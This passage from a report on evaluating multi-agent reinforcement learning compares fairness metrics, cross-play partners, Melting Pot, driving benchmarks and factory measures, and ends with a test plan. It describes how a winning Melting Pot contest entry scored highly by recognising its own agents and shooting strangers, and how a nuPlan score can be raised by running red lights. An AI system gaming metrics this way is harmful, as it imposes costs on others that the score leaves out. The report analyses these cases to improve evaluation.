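| Policy | Rewards | Total | Worst-off | Equality | Distance from frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 9, 6, 1 | 28 | 1 | 0.68 | 0 |
| B | 6, 6, 5, 5 | 22 | 5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A has a higher total reward than B, but B has higher equality and a higher reward for the worst-off car. Three of the cars do better under A and the fourth does much better under B, so the choice between them depends on a standard of fairness. C has the highest equality of the three, even though every car does worse under it than under B.

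The same problem is more extreme when cooperation collapses. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) points out that inequality is lowest after a collapse, because nobody gets anything. The formula for the Gini coefficient then divides zero by zero. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) avoids this by adding a small number to the denominator, which gives total collapse the same Gini coefficient as perfect sharing. The study also reports average resources and the share of agents that cooperate, which distinguish the two outcomes.

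The index also breaks down when rewards can be negative, as they often are in driving. Two cars with rewards of 3 and −2 have an equality of −1.5, which has no clear meaning.

The sum of agents' rewards means little if their designers value different things. *Deconstructing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Ajridi, Röpke and colleagues, 2023) splits the reward in a small driving simulator into parts, including progress, arrival, comfort, collisions and lane violations. Two companies might weight these parts differently, so their cars' seconds of delay and numbers of collisions are easier to compare than their rewards.

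The distance from the frontier is hard to measure outside small games because nobody knows where the frontier is. Researchers can compare a result only with the best outcomes they have found, so they may underestimate the distance. Calculating the price of anarchy also requires estimating the best possible total, and the result doesn't show which agents bear the loss.

### Choosing the test partners

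All these numbers depend on who else is on the road or in the factory during the test.

| Test partners | What they can reveal | What they cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same policy | Whether the policy works with itself | Whether other agents share its conventions |
| Separately trained agents | Whether conventions from different training runs match | How people would respond |
| Rule-based cars | Whether the car copes with simple drivers that brake for it | Whether it can settle a dispute with a driver who has plans of its own |
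| Human replay | Whether the car's timing fits what people did | What those people would have done if the car had behaved differently |
| People who react | How people respond to the car, including whether they exploit it | How often rare failures occur, because these tests are slow and small |

Cornelisse and colleagues argue that a car should do well among copies of itself, recorded drivers and rule-based drivers, because each test exposes a different kind of failure. For example, cars trained without human data and cars anchored to ten minutes of human data both collided in 1.0 per cent of scenes among copies of themselves. Among recorded drivers, the first group collided in 2.7 per cent of scenes and the second in 3.9 per cent.

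Recorded drivers can't react, and more recordings would not change that. Rahmani and colleagues suggest varying automated cars' behaviour in controlled trials on real roads to see how people respond. A short trial might still miss slow changes, such as drivers learning over several weeks that they can always push in front of a particular company's cars.

### A small cross-play table

Suppose one population has learned to drive on the left and another on the right, and both drive equally well. The table shows the share of head-on encounters in which the tested car gets past safely.

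| Tested car | Partner drives on the left | Partner drives on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Drives on the left | 1 | 0 |
| Drives on the right | 0 | 1 |

Each car scores 1 with cars from its own population and 0 with cars from the other. The cars are equally skilled, so the difference comes entirely from their conflicting conventions.

A small difference between a car's scores with familiar partners and with strangers is not enough to show that it drives well. A car that stops whenever it sees another vehicle might score only 0.3 with every partner, so the difference would be zero.

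Two training runs are also too few, because both may settle on the same side by chance. If each run is equally likely to settle on either side, the probability that five runs all agree is only 1 in 16.

When cars follow different driving conventions, the average success rate can hide how badly the minority does. If a tenth of the cars drive on the left, the rest drive on the right, and cars meet at random, 82 per cent of encounters go well. But right-driving cars succeed in 90 per cent of their encounters and left-driving cars in only 10 per cent, so researchers should report the minority's score separately.

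### Melting Pot's unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot, a set of tests from Google DeepMind, applies this idea to small video games. The *Melting Pot* page lists over 50 games and more than 256 test scenarios. Researchers can train agents in a game for as long as they like, but the agents don't meet their test partners, called the background population, until the test. The trained agents outnumber these partners in resident mode and are outnumbered by them in visitor mode.

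*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a game that combines a convention with a conflict of interest. Sixteen players plant berries, which ripen faster when more of them are the same colour. Half the players get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half prefer green. In one scenario, four trained agents that prefer red join twelve background agents that plant green. The four have to accept green, as a car would have to accept a local priority rule that put it at a disadvantage.

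The main score is the trained agents' average reward. Agapiou and colleagues rescale it so that 0 usually matches an agent that acts at random and 1 matches an agent trained directly on the test scenario. The rescaled score can be misleading. In a coin game, the random agent did so badly that every method appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent did best because it stayed out of the other cooks' way.

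Agents trained on the group's average reward generally scored lower than self-interested ones, but in the waste-clearing game Cleanup they were the only agents that did significantly better than random. A method that did well across games would have to adjust how heavily its agents weigh others' interests.

Melting Pot's strangers are also a limited sample. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) notes that agents trained by self-play can do well with these strangers only if they met similar behaviour in training. A population that has always kept right, for example, has no experience of drivers who keep left.

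### A contest that rewarded hostility to strangers

A 2023 contest tested entries on four of the games. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 8 of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier method across 51 scenarios. But the winning team had written its agents' rules by hand.

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* explains how these agents recognised each other. In a game about claiming territory, each one began by turning and firing a beam in a set pattern. The agents treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a stranger and tried to shoot it. Shooting strangers did not lower the team's score, because the score left out the strangers' rewards. Trivedi and colleagues found that many high-scoring entries left the background agents with low rewards, especially entries with hand-written rules.

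A car company could do something similar by having its cars recognise each other and make room only for their own fleet. A test that counted only that fleet's journey times would reward this.

*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results using labels for the social abilities each scenario required. The highest-scoring entries did particularly well when a scenario required none of these abilities. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating and following conventions. The estimates are rough because some abilities were tested in only a few scenarios and the labels predicted several entries' scores poorly.

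The contest also let teams see their scores on 12 of the 51 final scenarios during a ten-day practice phase and adjust their agents in response. Trivedi and colleagues recommend more varied scenarios, separate rankings for each game and several measures of welfare.

Google DeepMind's *Releases* page lists version 2.4.0 of dm-meltingpot, dated 19 December, as the latest. The year was probably 2024, since Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot* lists that version as more than a year old. The release corrected one contest scenario that had used the wrong background agent and deleted another that was a duplicate. The organisers have since moved to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a 2024 contest in which they tested these agents in unfamiliar social situations.

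### What driving benchmarks miss

Driving benchmarks have more realistic roads than Melting Pot, but most of them score one car at a time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested Gigaflow on three of them: nuPlan, Waymax and CARLA. Scenes in nuPlan and Waymax last 8 to 14 seconds and cover less than 100 metres, while CARLA's routes are 1 to 3 km long and take several minutes. If two cars wait five seconds for each other, most of an 8-second scene is over, and the test can't show whether they hesitated briefly or were deadlocked.

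The scoring rules also contradict one another. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The nuPlan score ignores red lights, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so a car can raise its score by running a red light. So a high nuPlan score does not show that a car obeys traffic signals.

Gigaflow's designers reviewed all 187 of its collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes and judged that their car was at fault in five. They attributed just over half to the benchmark's own cars, some of which swerved into the tested car. In most of the others, the scene began with their car already touching something, usually a pedestrian. These explanations are plausible, but the designers were judging their own system.

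They also blamed CARLA's traffic for the gridlocks that made up a third of Gigaflow's recorded infractions there. Blame is harder to assign in a gridlock than in a crash, because each car is waiting for another.

An automatic rule is more consistent but can miss bad driving. Cornelisse and colleagues count a collision as at-fault only if the tested car caused it, since recorded cars can run into it from behind. But a rule that excused every hit from behind would also excuse a car that had cut in sharply. Cornelisse and colleagues also report total collisions, which makes such cases easier to notice.

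**Realism.** The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Rahmani and colleagues explain that it runs a model 32 times from the same starting point and estimates how probable the recorded behaviour was under the model. It does this for nine features, such as speed and distance to the nearest object. The score for each feature is:

m = exp( (1/T) · Σ_t log p_t )

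Here p_t is the estimated probability of what happened at time t, and T is the number of time steps with valid data. If the probability is 0.5 at one step and 0.125 at the next, m is 0.25. The final score is a weighted average over the features, in which collisions and leaving the road usually count double.

A high score means that the simulated cars drive like the people in the recordings, including any who pushed in or blocked a junction, so it does not show that the cars cooperate well. Even when two cars could have crossed equally well in either order, a model scores lower if it favours the order that the recorded drivers didn't use.

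The next table applies these rules to a deadlock and to a car that saves time by forcing others to brake.

| Test | Deadlock | Car that makes others brake |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Likely to detect it on a long route, but not who caused it | Unlikely to detect it without a collision or another infraction |
| nuPlan | May give a car that makes no progress a score of zero, but scenes are short | May detect it if the cars come dangerously close |
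| Human replay | Can't detect a mutual deadlock, because recorded cars never wait for the tested car | Can't measure it, because recorded cars don't brake |
| Sim Agents realism score | Detects it only as a departure from recorded traffic | Detects it only as a departure from recorded traffic |

Measuring the effect on other drivers would fill much of this gap. Researchers could run a scene with the tested car, run it again with a reference driver in its place, and compare everyone's journey times. If the tested car arrives 3 seconds sooner but four others each arrive 2 seconds later, it has saved 3 seconds and delayed the others by a total of 8. Agapiou and colleagues propose a similar check for Melting Pot, testing whether the background agents' average reward falls when the trained agents join them.

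Rahmani and colleagues also list post-encroachment time, the gap between one car leaving a shared patch of road and the next one entering it. A very short gap can reveal a near miss that a collision count leaves out. To detect deadlocks, researchers must keep the reactive cars running long enough to see whether any of them eventually moves.

### Measuring a shared factory

Factory operators usually care about throughput, the number of jobs finished in a given time, and about lateness. Neither shows how the plant treats each customer. Suppose two customers have five jobs each and the plant finishes all ten during a shift. If the first customer's jobs are all on time and the second's are each 2 hours late, the average lateness is 1 hour, the same as if all ten jobs were 1 hour late.

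| Measure | One customer always on time | Both customers equally late |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished | 10 | 10 |
| Total lateness | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Jobs on time | 50% | 0% |
| Average lateness for the worse-off customer | 2 hours | 1 hour |

Both schedules have the same throughput and total lateness. The first completes a larger share of jobs on time, but the worse-off customer's lateness is lower under the second.

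Throughput can also hide blocked robots. If four robots out of 100 deadlock in a corner and the rest keep working, deliveries may fall by only about 4 per cent, which could look like ordinary variation. Measuring how long each robot stands still would reveal the problem. Robots in a queue, which will move when a machine becomes free, should be counted separately from robots that are all waiting for each other.

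When agents trade, a test should also compare each customer's result with what they would have had without trading. In the earlier Smartfactory trade, a price of 2 gives the seller only a quarter of the benefit, while a price of 3 would divide it equally. A customer who ends up worse off than without trading has a reason to leave, even if the scheme raises the total.

The factory and warehouse studies in earlier sections are hard to compare because they use different measures. Schmid and colleagues report combined reward, Damani and colleagues report deliveries per step, and Akatsuka and colleagues report a score based on profit and punctuality. Melting Pot includes a game called *Factory of the Commons*, but its main score is again the trained agents' average reward, which does not show whose job was late.

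Among the 2025 and 2026 studies in this report, the programmers' queue in *Worse Together* comes closest to a factory test with separately owned agents. But its agents are language models, its machines run software tests, and the paper mainly reports the total value for all users.

### A minimal test plan

A useful test of learning agents needs to vary their partners, their share of the population and the strength of the conflict. The following plan would cover all three in simulation:

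1. Choose three levels of conflict. In the give-way game, the car that goes first and the car that waits could earn 2 and 2, 3 and 1, or 4 and 0. The total is always 4, so only the conflict changes. In a factory, one customer could have the urgent job in 50, 75 or 100 per cent of encounters.
2. Train five populations separately at each level, which takes 15 training runs.
3. Test each population with copies of itself, with the other four populations from its level, and with rule-based agents. In the tests with other agents, let the tested population make up 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the total.
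4. Report total delay, the worst-off agent's delay, the inequality between agents, collisions and deadlocks for every condition. Report the effect on the partners separately.

Seven combinations of partners and shares at each of three levels of conflict give 21 conditions. For cars, researchers should add human replay and a smaller trial with people in a driving simulator. The Melting Pot contest showed that designers should not see scores on the final test scenarios while they can still adjust their agents.

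Each condition needs enough encounters to detect rare failures. To be 95 per cent confident that deadlocks occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, researchers would need about 3,000 independent encounters with no deadlocks.

The pattern of failures would help identify their cause. If agents fail with separately trained partners even when going first and waiting bring the same reward, their conventions probably don't match. If they fail only when the conflict is strong, and do so even with copies of themselves, the rewards are a more likely cause, and a shared convention may not be enough to fix the problem. If they do well but their partners' delays rise, they may be gaining by making their partners wait.
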